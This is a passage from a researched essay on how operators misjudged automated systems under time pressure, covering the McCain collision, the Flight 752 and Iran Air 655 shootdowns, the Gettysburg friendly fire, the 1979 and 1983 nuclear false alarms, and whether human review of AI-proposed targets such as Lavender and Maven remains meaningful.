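Sanchez looked at the rudder indicator, which showed zero, and could not understand why the ship was turning. The reading was correct, a sign that something other than the rudders was turning the ship. But after months of steering alarms, he and his second-in-command kept looking for a steering fault.

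### Why more button presses made it worse

The officers next tried to steer from the stern. The helm on the bridge and the stern station each had a large red button that took control for that station. Many of the crew believed that the button on the bridge sent control to the stern. At 5:23:01 a sailor at the stern pressed the button there and gained control. Seconds later, a sailor on the bridge pressed the other button, meaning to help, and took control back. The stern station regained it at 5:23:27.

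Bordeaux's wheel therefore worked again for a few seconds. According to NTSB findings reprinted by PassageMaker, pressing the helm's red button two minutes earlier would have solved the original problem. Instead, the transfers made the turn worse, because the stern console's rudder setting was almost fully left when it took control, and the rudders briefly swung that way.

The crew were searching for a single fault while changing the station in control, the speed of one propeller and the angle of the rudders. The effect of each input also depended on a setting they had misread. They could not learn much from the ship's response because they didn't know which of their actions had caused it.

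At 5:23:58, three minutes and 19 seconds after Bordeaux's call, the Alnic MC struck the McCain's port side, killing ten sailors and injuring 48. The Washington Examiner's *'30 seconds'* reports that the NTSB thought the crew could still have avoided the collision 30 seconds before impact. The stern station regained control at about that time, but the sailors' attempt to steer right from there came too late.

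The tanker's crew had little help interpreting the turn and assumed the destroyer would pass safely ahead, according to Singapore's official report, the Transport Safety Investigation Bureau's *Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018). The McCain's crew had switched on red lights on the mast but did not announce the loss of steering to nearby ships, although their emergency procedure required it.

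In *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC*, the NTSB named the Navy's poor oversight as the probable cause, saying it led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. It found that the design of the touch-screen controls made the crew's errors more likely. The Navy told ProPublica that there was no single cause and stood by its view that the system had not played a major role. It had charged Sanchez with homicide, but he pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty. The Navy told every destroyer captain to divide steering and speed between two sailors, as Sanchez had done. The NTSB's explanation is more convincing, because sailors with so little training were unlikely to notice a small label in an emergency. *Machine Failing* traces such designs to a procurement process that consults sailors too late.

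### Ukraine International Airlines flight 752

At about 2:00 a.m. on 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American troops. It expected the United States to strike back, so it put its air defences on the highest alert and placed mobile missile launchers around Tehran, but it left the airspace over the city open. At 6:12 a.m. a Ukrainian Boeing 737 took off from Tehran's main airport. Less than three minutes later, the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, fired at it from a missile launcher. All 176 people aboard died. Iran denied for three days that a missile had hit the aircraft, then admitted it and blamed human error.

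Global Affairs Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) uses open sources and classified intelligence to examine the final report that Iran's accident investigators published in March 2021. According to Iran, the crew moved the launcher 100 metres at 4:54 a.m. and did not realign it to north, so its direction readings were off by 105 degrees. The launcher stayed on standby until 6:07, five minutes before the flight took off.

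A radar measures a target's direction relative to the vehicle that carries it, so the system needs the vehicle's heading to calculate a compass direction. If the heading is wrong by 105 degrees, the direction of everything on the screen is wrong by the same amount. An aircraft to the south-east, at 135 degrees, could appear at 240 degrees, roughly south-west. The airport was south-east of the launcher and Iraq lay to the south-west, so the airliner would have seemed to come from the direction in which the crew expected an attack.

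This kind of error is hard to notice from inside the vehicle because it rotates the whole picture without distorting it. Targets stay at the right distance from the launcher and from each other, and move at the right speed. The crew could discover the error only by comparing the picture with something whose true direction they knew.

According to Iran's timeline of the attack, the operator detected the aircraft at 6:13:56 and classed it as a threat, apparently a cruise missile. At 6:14:19 he tried to report it to a coordination centre, whose permission he needed to fire. The message did not get through, and the centre's recordings contain no trace of it. Having had no reply, he fired at 6:14:39 and launched a second missile 30 seconds later.

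### What Canada disputes

The Canadian team accepts the core of this account. It found no evidence that anyone planned the attack or that the operator knew he was firing at an airliner. The known features of the launcher are consistent with a misalignment, but the team does not think a misalignment explains the shootdown, and it calls Iran's report evasive.

It first questions whether the move caused the error. A crew would normally drive such a launcher 100 metres under its own power, and a drive that short does not usually require realignment. Switching the launcher off and carrying it on a trailer could have caused the error, but the team found no evidence that this happened.

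The standby period matters more. If the launcher was on standby for as long as Iran says, flight 752 was the first departure the operator could have tracked after the move, so neither he nor his superiors had an earlier chance to notice the error. The team finds it hard to believe that a launcher on the highest alert sat inactive for over an hour, and thinks it was probably working throughout. If so, each of the four other airliners that left on similar routes between 5:00 and 5:39 should also have appeared in the wrong place. If the operator followed the procedure Iran describes, he would have contacted his superiors about them, and they should have noticed that the directions he reported did not match their own.

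Canada's version raises the question of why the operator fired on the fifth airliner and not on the first four. His superiors may have identified the first four for him and then lost contact with him. In that case, the failed message would matter more than the misalignment. Only the launcher's records could settle this, and Iran has not released them.

The team also could not confirm that the operator ever sent the message. An Iranian general suggested that jamming or an overloaded network kept it from getting through, but the team found no sign of jamming and thought overload more likely. The team also noted that a network failure should have affected other launchers, and Iran has not said that it did.

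The operator may have had other ways to identify the aircraft. The misalignment would not have changed the aircraft's apparent speed or hidden its climb, and both should have helped distinguish a departing airliner from an incoming cruise missile. But the team did not know how precisely this launcher displayed height. The airliner's transponder was working, but Russian identification equipment may use a different radio band from civilian transponders, and it is unclear whether the launcher had such equipment. Iran's military had approved the flight's departure about 20 minutes before the attack, but nobody outside Iran knows whether that information reached the launcher.

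Canada had an interest in the outcome because the dead included 55 of its citizens and 30 permanent residents, and it was seeking reparations. Outsiders also cannot check its classified evidence. Iran's interest was stronger, and its investigators declared the military's actions outside their scope. International rules put the country where a crash happens in charge of the investigation, even if its own forces shot the aircraft down. Canada has since pressed for changes to those rules, according to Transport Canada's *Background Overview of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752*.

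### What the operators could have seen

Much of what the two crews did made sense given what they believed. A helmsman whose wheel has no effect should report a loss of steering, and a ship that cannot steer should slow down. An operator who sees a cruise missile approaching from Iraq should report it at once. The launch is harder to defend. The operator thought he was under attack because his picture of the situation was false, but on Iran's account he still needed permission to fire, and he did not have it just because the coordination centre had not replied.

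The displays did show some evidence that the operators were wrong. On the McCain, the screens named the station in control and the rudder indicator read zero. The launcher's radar could measure an aircraft's height and speed, although how clearly the operator saw them is unknown. But the evidence was small or needed interpretation, and the operators already had an explanation that seemed to fit.

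The McCain accident also shows that the power to intervene is of little use without knowledge of the machine's state. The crew had working rudders, working engines and several stations from which to use them, but, as the Naval Safety Command later put it, they lacked clarity about "who had control of what".

Each false belief would have needed different feedback to correct it. When Bordeaux turned a wheel that was not in control, a large message beside it could have shown which station was. Requiring both sailors to confirm a transfer, as the normal mode did, would have alerted Mitchell. Mechanical levers could have revealed the split throttles, because a sailor can see and feel that one lever is forward of the other. The NTSB, quoted by Riviera, noted that touch screens lack this kind of feedback. In 2019 the Navy planned to fit physical throttles and simpler screens to new destroyers and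 to 32 existing ones. A warning that two stations had different rudder settings would have dealt with the sudden swing to the left.

Another general alarm probably would not have helped, since the crew had already received 63 that month. A useful signal has to identify the state that the operator has misjudged. Developers face the same design problem when they decide what an AI agent's supervisor should see.

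The launcher crew needed an independent check on direction. After every move, they could have compared one known airliner's bearing on their own radar with its bearing on their superiors' radar, and a difference of 105 degrees would have been obvious. In some countries, crews of older missile systems mark civilian air routes on the radar screen and confirm them with their superiors. On a misaligned screen, though, an airliner would appear outside its marked route and might look more suspicious, unless the crew had already noticed the same shift in earlier flights.

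The operator needed a delivery receipt to know that his message had failed. Without one, an operator cannot tell whether his superiors are still deciding or never received the message. A failure warning would have given him a reason to try another channel, but it would have had to appear almost immediately because, according to Iran's timeline, he fired 20 seconds after trying to send the message.

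## How much can a person judge in the minutes or seconds available?

The launcher operator near Tehran fired 20 seconds after his message failed, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute. Operators can spend only part of such time thinking, because they also have to detect the object, query it, talk to other units and leave the interceptor enough time to fly.

### A time budget

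Suppose a radar first detects an object 40 kilometres away, flying straight towards it at 300 metres per second, slightly below the speed of sound. The object will arrive in about 133 seconds (40,000 ÷ 300). The defenders want to destroy it at least 10 kilometres away, using an interceptor that averages 1,000 metres per second. The figures in the table are illustrative and do not describe a real weapon.

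| Use of the time | Seconds spent | Seconds left |
|---|---|---|
| Object detected at 40 km | 0 | 133 |
| Last 10 km, kept as a safety margin | 33 | 100 |
| Interceptor's flight out to 10 km | 10 | 90 |
| Radar confirms a steady track | 10 | 80 |
| IFF query and comparison of flight profile | 15 | 65 |
| Radio calls to headquarters and other units | 30 | 35 |
| Launch procedure | 5 | 30 |

The person has 30 of the 133 seconds for judgement. In general, the time left for judgement is (D − d)/v − d/u − s, where D is the distance at first detection, d is the distance at which the interceptor must hit, v and u are the speeds of the object and the interceptor, and s is the time the other steps take (60 seconds in this example).

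Those 60 seconds do not shrink when the object appears closer, so the time left to judge depends heavily on distance. If the radar detects the object at 80 kilometres, the person has about 163 seconds, more than five times as long. At 20 kilometres the crew is 37 seconds short and must skip steps, give up some of the safety margin or let the machine fire by itself. Cutting the radio calls from 30 seconds to 10 would gain as much time as detecting the object six kilometres farther away.

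Real crews do some of these steps at the same time, which saves time. But the budget also leaves no time for anything else the person in charge has to do, and the captain of USS Vincennes was in the middle of a gun battle.

### Seven minutes aboard USS Vincennes

Vincennes carried Aegis, a naval system that links radar, computers and missiles and can track several hundred contacts at once. In July 1988 the ship was in the Persian Gulf, where the US Navy was escorting tankers during the Iran-Iraq War. On the morning of 3 July, Vincennes and the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery were fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air flight 655 took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Civilian and military aircraft shared the airport, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there.

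Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the American inquiry. His report, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), combines the crew's testimony with the ship's recording tapes, which specialists used to reconstruct what Aegis had measured at each moment.

The radar picked up the airliner at 10:17 a.m., 47 nautical miles away. (A nautical mile is 1.85 kilometres, and all miles below are nautical.) Seven minutes and five seconds later, Captain Will Rogers decided to fire. He had first heard of a possible threat only about three minutes and 40 seconds earlier. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, estimated that the final window for deciding was less than a minute.

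Rogers focused on the gunboats for much of this time because he considered them the more immediate danger. One of the ship's two main guns had jammed, so the ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim the other. The turn threw books and loose equipment around the combat information center, the darkened room from which the crew fought.

Rogers had planned to fire when the aircraft came within 20 miles, but he held off, partly because the ship had detected no radar emissions from it. The aircraft took about a minute and a half to cover the next ten miles. The crew could have used that time to correct their mistake, but the information that reached Rogers became less accurate.

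### Why the crew thought it was an F-14

The airliner's transponder sent code 6760 in Mode III, which both civilian and military aircraft use, and Aegis recorded that code throughout the flight. But on a separate display for IFF replies, the sailor responsible for identification saw a code in Mode II, a military mode. American intelligence had linked that code to Iranian F-14s.

The reply probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. The sailor had selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. Its symbol moved towards the ship, but the area from which his display accepted replies stayed over the airport until someone moved it by hand. Atmospheric conditions that morning could carry signals unusually far. Like the launcher crew near Tehran, he was wrong about how his equipment was configured, and he thought the reply came from the airliner.

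The military code appeared briefly and did not return. By then the sailor had announced over the ship's internal circuit that the aircraft might be an F-14. Another crew member had typed "F-14" beside the track on the large shared screen, so the crew's guess appeared alongside the radar's measurements.

Some of the crew looked for another explanation. According to Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the anti-air warfare coordinator had a sailor check the schedule of civilian flights. The sailor found no matching flight, partly because the room was dark, the flight was late, and Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones. An officer also stood up and told Rogers that the aircraft might be a commercial airliner, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him.

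Rogers had reasons to expect an attack. Iranian fighters had flown from Bandar Abbas during a battle with the US Navy in April, and intelligence reports had warned of an operation around the Fourth of July. An Iraqi aircraft had hit the frigate USS Stark by mistake the year before. The approaching aircraft also did not answer radio warnings, but the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for, and Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy to monitor the distress frequency.

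But there was also reason to doubt that the aircraft was an F-14. Fogarty's list of F-14 patrols from Bandar Abbas has eight entries for the week before the shootdown, while the airport had ten civilian departures scheduled for 3 July alone. Flight 655 was the only one due to leave before noon, so the crew had one specific airliner to rule out.

### The climb that the crew reported as a descent

Aegis recorded the airliner climbing continuously until the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet. The ship's radar and the airliner's own altitude signal both showed the climb.

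The altitude reports that reached Rogers were correct until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. Then the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed track data around the room, began to report that it was descending. His first report of a descent came 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers decided to fire. Rogers' chief adviser on air defence had a readout in front of him that showed the aircraft climbing, but he passed on the reports without checking the readout. He testified that he "had no reason to doubt them".

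He would not have needed long to see the altitude rising. Between 16 and 12 miles from the ship, the recorded altitude rose from 11,230 to 12,370 feet. At that rate, two readings ten seconds apart would have differed by about 300 feet. But the large screens could not show altitude in real time, so to compare readings an operator had to look at a small readout and remember the previous number.

Fogarty could not establish why the coordinator misreported the altitude. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts new information to fit what they already believe. Fogarty also considered the simpler explanation that the coordinator may have confused range with altitude, or may have called out only the range, which was falling, and others took it for altitude.

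Rogers later offered another explanation. *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992), a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, examined it. Vincennes first labeled the airliner track 4474. The frigate USS Sides reported the same aircraft as 4131, and Aegis merged the two tracks and kept 4131 without alerting anyone. Another ship then gave the free number, 4474, to an American A-6 attack aircraft descending over the Gulf of Oman. When Rogers asked what 4474 was doing, a sailor typed in the number and got the A-6's data.

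The official timeline partly supports this. As the airliner neared 20 miles, one operator called up track 4474 for five seconds and got data for an aircraft 110 miles away at 11,900 feet. Fogarty ruled out a mix-up over the number 4131, but that does not rule out one over 4474. The reused number could explain why some of the crew remembered a descent beginning at about that point. It does not easily explain the coordinator's repeated reports about a minute later, because he remembered the correct altitude at 15 miles, so he was apparently reading the right track. Rogers himself called the number only part of the explanation, and he had an interest in an explanation that put less weight on his crew's stress.

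The crew's memories were also unreliable. Several sailors remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet before or at the moment the missiles hit. The aircraft passed that altitude as falling wreckage, 33 seconds after the first missile struck it. The Pentagon's first public account repeated the crew's version. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described an aircraft diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, outside the air corridor.

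### Did the error decide the outcome?

The officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the altitude reports affected the decision to fire. Crowe thought the altitude report was unlikely to have changed the decision, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked the ship. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been decisive. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if Aegis had been his only source of tactical information.

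The order of events gives Crist's view some support. When Rogers chose not to fire at 20 miles, he had already heard that the aircraft was an F-14 and that it was not answering. After that, two things changed: the aircraft came closer, and the crew reported that it was descending. Either could have led him to fire, and the tapes don't show how much each mattered.

USS Sides, about 18 miles from Vincennes, tracked the same aircraft for nearly as long. Its captain judged the aircraft harmless based on how far from his ship it would pass, what an F-14 could do to a ship, the lack of radar emissions, and past experience. Two of his crew recognised it as a regular airline service and remembered telling the officer in charge of the ship's weapons, who did not remember hearing it. The published timeline, from which the Pentagon removed some entries, contains no message passing the captain's judgement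 to Vincennes. Sides had an easier task because it was not fighting gunboats and the aircraft was not flying towards it. But the case shows that seven minutes could be enough to reach the right answer, even on a frigate without Aegis.

### USS Gettysburg and the faults nobody passed on

In December 2024, USS Gettysburg, another Aegis cruiser, was coordinating air defence for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts in the Red Sea. The Houthi movement in Yemen had tried to attack US Navy forces there more than 200 times since October 2023. At 11:25 p.m. GMT on 21 December (22 December local time), Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18s returning to the carrier.

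The ship relied on two systems, IFF and Link 16, to recognise friendly jets. Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* explains that Link 16 is a data network through which an aircraft automatically reports its position and identity to other units. Both systems had been unreliable for weeks. The Navy released its investigation on 4 December 2025, and The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the faults. Gettysburg had repeatedly lost Link 16. Its IFF sometimes displayed old data, left out replies in the newest military mode, or failed to match them to tracks.

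The crew also knew little about that night's plan. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group, and a shortage of fuel tankers had cut an earlier ten-day joint exercise to two days. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025), Gettysburg's crew took no part in planning the strikes on Yemen, and members of the watch team did not understand when the aircraft would leave or return.

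Several things then went wrong within hours. Air Force Times reports that Link 16 failed from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m. The Houthis responded sooner than the Americans expected, and commanders diverted some of the strike aircraft to defend against drones and missiles. As those aircraft returned, a helicopter was landing on Gettysburg, so the crew had to reduce the ship's radar coverage. The radar on an airborne warning plane overhead was also faulty.

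The watch in Gettysburg's combat information center changed at about the same time. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators did not know IFF was malfunctioning, although they should have been able to tell from other data that the jets were friendly. They believed all friendly aircraft had landed. The two F/A-18s appeared as "unknown", and the crew took them for anti-ship cruise missiles.

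Gettysburg fired two missiles within about a minute. The two airmen in the first jet saw one of them launch and assumed it was aimed at a drone, until it turned towards them. They ejected just before it hit, and both survived. The second missile passed about 30 metres behind a second jet. The ship's crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire.

"Stop shooting at us," someone called over the radio. The group's battle watch captain, the duty officer who could have ordered a ceasefire, did not do so for almost five minutes. According to The War Zone, others did call for a ceasefire, but people on the ship ignored or did not hear them. An order would have had to arrive within seconds to prevent the second launch. Without one in the following minutes, other returning aircraft remained at risk, since nobody had yet established that the mistake was over.

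Press accounts of the investigation do not give the time between the captain's first warning and the launch. Fortune (2024) reported that Houthi attacks had sometimes left sailors "just seconds" to decide. But the crew had much longer to deal with the underlying problem. At the change of watch, when no missile was approaching, someone could have told the new operators in a few seconds not to rely on IFF. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, wrote that a better assessment of the group's condition would have encouraged "a questioning attitude".

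In *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), U.S. Fleet Forces Command blames too little joint training, poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for crew members speaking up when they see a problem. Investigators also criticised the crew for relying too heavily on the ship's technology (Breaking Defense, 2025). The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failure contributed, which is hard to reconcile with its own description of the IFF and radar faults. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis, and it found that the IFF problem affected other ships too.

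Trusting the machine more would have helped the crew of the Vincennes, because the recorded altitude was right and the spoken reports were wrong. It would have made matters worse on the Gettysburg, where the display lacked the information that identified the jets. Both crews needed to know which readings they could rely on at that moment.

### The false attack of 9 November 1979

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado collects warnings of missile attacks on the United States and Canada. In the early hours of 9 November 1979, its screens showed a massive Soviet attack. The same picture appeared at the headquarters of the US bomber and missile forces and at the Pentagon's command centre.

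Software that simulated an attack had reached the live display. According to the National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012), engineers had been testing a NORAD computer with the simulation and could not explain why it moved to the live display. NORAD's commander later said that nobody could reproduce the failure. Many accounts, including the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, say that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake, which *False Warnings* calls a distortion.

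Staff had little time. American satellites could give 25 to 30 minutes' warning of missiles launched from Soviet territory, but the display showed more than 200 missiles launched from submarines, which could arrive much sooner if the submarines were near the coast. One official estimated that a president would have had three to seven minutes to order retaliation.

Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the alarm to President Jimmy Carter in a memo forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979). Officers at the bomber headquarters and the Pentagon were able to notice inconsistencies within 60 seconds because they received data directly from the sensors as well as through NORAD's computer. The satellites were working normally and showed no launches, and the radars showed no missiles from submarines. In less than six minutes, officers on an emergency conference call concluded that the warning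 was false.

This check was fully independent. The satellites detected the heat of rocket engines and the radars detected objects in flight, so a fault in NORAD's display could not affect both. Staff also already had reason to doubt the warning, because relations with Moscow were fairly calm. NORAD officers later told a senator they had thought a false alarm very likely almost from the start.

The response was still not harmless. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, the command post without the president. Inter Press Service's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) reports that bomber and missile forces went on full alert, but Brown's memo states that nobody raised the alert level of the nuclear forces. Robert Gates, a later defense secretary, tells a well-known story in his memoir in which Brzezinski was one minute from calling Carter when he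 learned that the alarm was false. That story is hard to reconcile with Brown's account, in which officials found the anomalies so quickly that they never convened the higher-level conference that would have included the president.

Brown had reason to make the system look safe. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, has argued that the same alarm could have been much more dangerous if it had come during a crisis or a Soviet missile test. The next June, a faulty chip costing 46 cents caused displays to show two and then 200 approaching missiles. The sensors again detected no missiles, and commanders called off further action, although bomber crews had already started their engines.

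### Stanislav Petrov's alarm of 26 September 1983

The situation in 1983 was far more tense. Two years earlier, the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, had made detecting Western preparations for a nuclear strike its main objective, according to a speech by its chairman that the National Security Archive (2018) published. Senior Soviet officials feared, to varying degrees, that the West might strike first.

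Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov ran the night shift at a bunker south of Moscow that received data from early-warning satellites. Shortly after midnight on 26 September, the system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. A missile from the American Midwest would have taken roughly half an hour to arrive, but Petrov had only a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the warning was real, and he told them it was a false alarm.

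Petrov said in interviews years later that he expected an American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, so five made little sense. He also distrusted the satellite system, which was new and, in his opinion, not ready for service. Still, he once put the odds that the alarm was false at only about even.

Ground-based radars could check the satellite warning independently, but only after missiles had risen above the horizon. Petrov had to decide before the radars could confirm or rule out an attack. They later detected no missiles. Soviet investigators concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the flames of rocket engines. The account of Petrov's reasoning depends mostly on his own memory, and there is no public record of that night comparable to the Aegis tapes.

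### Time, checks and doubt compared

| Case | Time available | Independent check | Prior reason for doubt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | About 7 minutes from detection; under 4 for the captain | Recorded altitude and another ship's judgement; neither corrected the last reports | A joint airport with regular civilian flights | Airliner shot down, 290 killed |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Unclear; two launches within about a minute | IFF and Link 16 unreliable; other data not used | Weeks of faults, unknown to the new watch | One jet lost, one narrowly missed |
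| NORAD, 1979 | Anomalies noticed within 1 minute, alarm judged false in under 6 | Satellites and radars showed no attack | Calm relations with Moscow | Alarm dismissed |
| Petrov, 1983 | A few minutes | Ground radars, too late for his first report | Only five missiles; a new, distrusted system | Alarm dismissed |

Time alone does not explain why some people judged correctly and others did not. The Vincennes crew had slightly longer from detection to decision than the Americans needed to dismiss the 1979 alarm, and Petrov may have had no more time than Rogers. But the officers in 1979 could give the alarm their full attention, while Rogers was also directing a gun battle.

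The independent check made the largest difference in 1979. Staff already had direct lines to the satellites and radars, so they could compare sources within a minute. The Vincennes crew also had good evidence available, but someone had to think to look at it, and the adviser responsible for doing so saw no reason to. A check saves time only if people set it up beforehand and use it routinely.

Petrov's case suggests that a prior reason for doubt can be enough when the check comes too late. His doubt was enough because he had a definite idea of what a real attack would look like and could see that the alarm did not match. The officer on Vincennes who suggested that the aircraft might be a commercial airliner also had a doubt, but he had nothing to support it, and others in the room had already announced an F-14.

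Two other differences could explain much of the contrast. Rogers and the captain of Gettysburg could fire their ships' missiles themselves, and they believed that waiting might kill their crews within a minute or two. Petrov and the NORAD staff had no weapons to fire and advised their superiors instead. Any retaliation would have needed further decisions, so they had more room for error, whether they reported a false alarm or dismissed a real attack.

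An alarm was also more likely to be real in the Red Sea than in the two nuclear cases, because the Houthis had fired at American ships many times, whereas no country has ever launched a nuclear attack on the United States or the Soviet Union. An officer who dismissed every nuclear warning would have been right every time so far, but a captain in the Red Sea who dismissed every warning could have lost his ship. The two nuclear cases therefore show that people can reject a false alarm, but not that the same people would have recognised a real one.

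Four cases chosen because they are famous cannot show how much each factor contributes. They leave out the alarms that crews handled correctly and the real attacks that crews stopped in time. A fair test would compare many decisions made under similar conditions. Some of the records needed for this exist. American ships in the Gulf logged 150 radio challenges to aircraft in the month before flight 655. Of these, 125 were addressed to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners, so crews had far more practice at warning off military aircraft than at recognising that they had challenged a civilian flight by mistake.

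## Does human review still work when software proposes the targets?

The crews in the naval and missile cases had only minutes because something seemed to be flying towards them. An army can study a fixed target, such as a building, for years before a war. But reviewers can still run out of time if commanders want strikes faster than anyone can check the targets, a pace that decision-support systems make possible.

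### From finding a target to approving one

An analyst looking for a weapons store without software to propose targets starts from the evidence. She compares satellite images taken months apart, reads intercepted messages, watches who comes and goes, and gradually builds a case. This is slow, but she also sees things she was not looking for, such as children queuing at a gate.

A reviewer who works from a program's list of targets starts with the program's conclusion. The screen shows a location, a label such as "weapons store", perhaps a score, and a suggested bomb. The images and messages behind the label may be several clicks away, or in a database that the reviewer cannot open. The reviewer therefore looks for a reason to reject the target, and approves it if there seems to be none. If the program never received an image showing children at the location, nothing on the screen indicates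 that the image is missing.

Searching for targets by hand does not guarantee accuracy either. In 2015, two years before the Pentagon started its AI programme Project Maven, an American gunship fired on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for over an hour and killed 42 people. The strike team had mistaken the building for a Taliban target, according to ProPublica's *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (2026). A program can also compare more images than any analyst has time for. But a reviewer adds a real check only if they have evidence besides the program's own and enough time to use it.

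### Lavender and the Gospel

The best-known claim that human review had become a formality concerns Israel's war in Gaza. In November 2023, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham wrote in +972 Magazine about the Gospel, a targeting system that recommends buildings and other structures. In April 2024, he wrote there about Lavender, which marks people, after interviewing six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war.

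According to the officers, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. At one point it had marked 37,000 people. One officer, also quoted in Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), reported spending 20 seconds on each target, handling dozens a day, and contributing nothing as a human reviewer except "a stamp of approval".

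The officers told Abraham that the army approved wide use of Lavender about two weeks into the war, after staff had checked several hundred names by hand and found that 90% were correct. The other 10% had a loose connection to a militant group or none at all. At that rate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 names would have been wrong. Reviewers did not have to examine the raw intelligence. For junior suspects, they mostly checked that the target was a man, because the armed groups have no female fighters.

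That check could catch only a few of the errors the officers described. If a militant had given his phone to his wife, a reviewer who heard her voice would reject the target. But a male cousin who had been given the phone would pass, as would a man the program had confused with a militant of the same name. The program also sometimes marked police and civil defence workers, whose communications resembled those of militants, and the men among them would pass too.

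The Israeli military denied the central claim. It told +972 and The Guardian that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict who is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people the army may attack. The military said its analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and in the army's own directives.

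The military and the officers disagree about what the software does. On the review, the military described what its rules require while the officers described what they had done, so both accounts could be true if nobody enforced the rules. Six anonymous witnesses cannot show how common the 20-second reviews were, and the army has not released the records that could. The 10% error rate also comes from the army's own sample, so the real rate may have been higher or lower.

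### What Maven does

The American counterpart is the Maven Smart System, made by the data-analysis company Palantir. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), an article on the news site Semafor, describes it as a single program that combines satellite images, radar and intelligence reports. Staff plan strikes by clicking and dragging, which takes minutes instead of hours or days. Maven can also suggest targets, rank them and recommend munitions. It uses Anthropic's language model Claude to scan and summarise documents.

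The military values the system mainly for its speed. According to Airwars, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who then led the agency responsible for much of Maven, said it could handle 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. He also said a team of 20 using it had outperformed the 2,000 people who worked on targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

Maven's image recognition used to be much less impressive. Air Force Times reports that, in Pentagon data published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. These figures are too old to describe the current version, and they do little to explain the strike in Minab, where the target was a fixed building that American databases had listed for years.

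### The morning of 28 February 2026

The Shajareh Tayyebeh ("Good Tree") elementary school is in Minab, a city in southern Iran. It is one of more than 30 schools with that name for families close to Iran's Revolutionary Guard or other state bodies, although many local children also attended. The building was once part of a neighbouring Guard base.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on a Saturday, a school day there. Bombs began to fall on Tehran at around 9:40 a.m., and the school's staff phoned parents to collect their children. The Associated Press reconstructed what followed in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike that killed* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). One father picked up his ten-year-old son and offered a lift to two young relatives, who said their father was on the way. Ten minutes later he heard the explosions. Munitions hit at least five buildings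 in the compound, and the school collapsed.

Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds, according to most accounts, though the Associated Press could not verify the number. The investigative group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk striking next to the school, and the United States is the only party to the war known to have these missiles.

Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. The lowest is the Minab prosecutor's final figure, which Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) breaks down into 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian casualties, identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children, and puts the total between 157 and 168. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths. Iranian state media soon gave a total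 of 168, but later reports cite them as saying that 168 children and 14 adults died, a total of 182. Iranian authorities told The New York Times that at least 175 people had died, and Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) put the toll at about 180.

The lower counts deserve more weight because Airwars matched its count to named people and the prosecutor's count is itemised. Of the 120 pupils on the prosecutor's list, 73 were boys, although many reports call Shajareh Tayyebeh a girls' school.

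### How the school stayed on the target list

US Central Command took the coordinates from outdata data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to a New York Times report cited by Human Rights Watch (2026). The data still listed the school as part of the Guard's naval base. But Gizmodo notes that a fence was built between the school and the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. Public maps had marked the building as a school since at least 2013, and satellite images from 2018 showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch.

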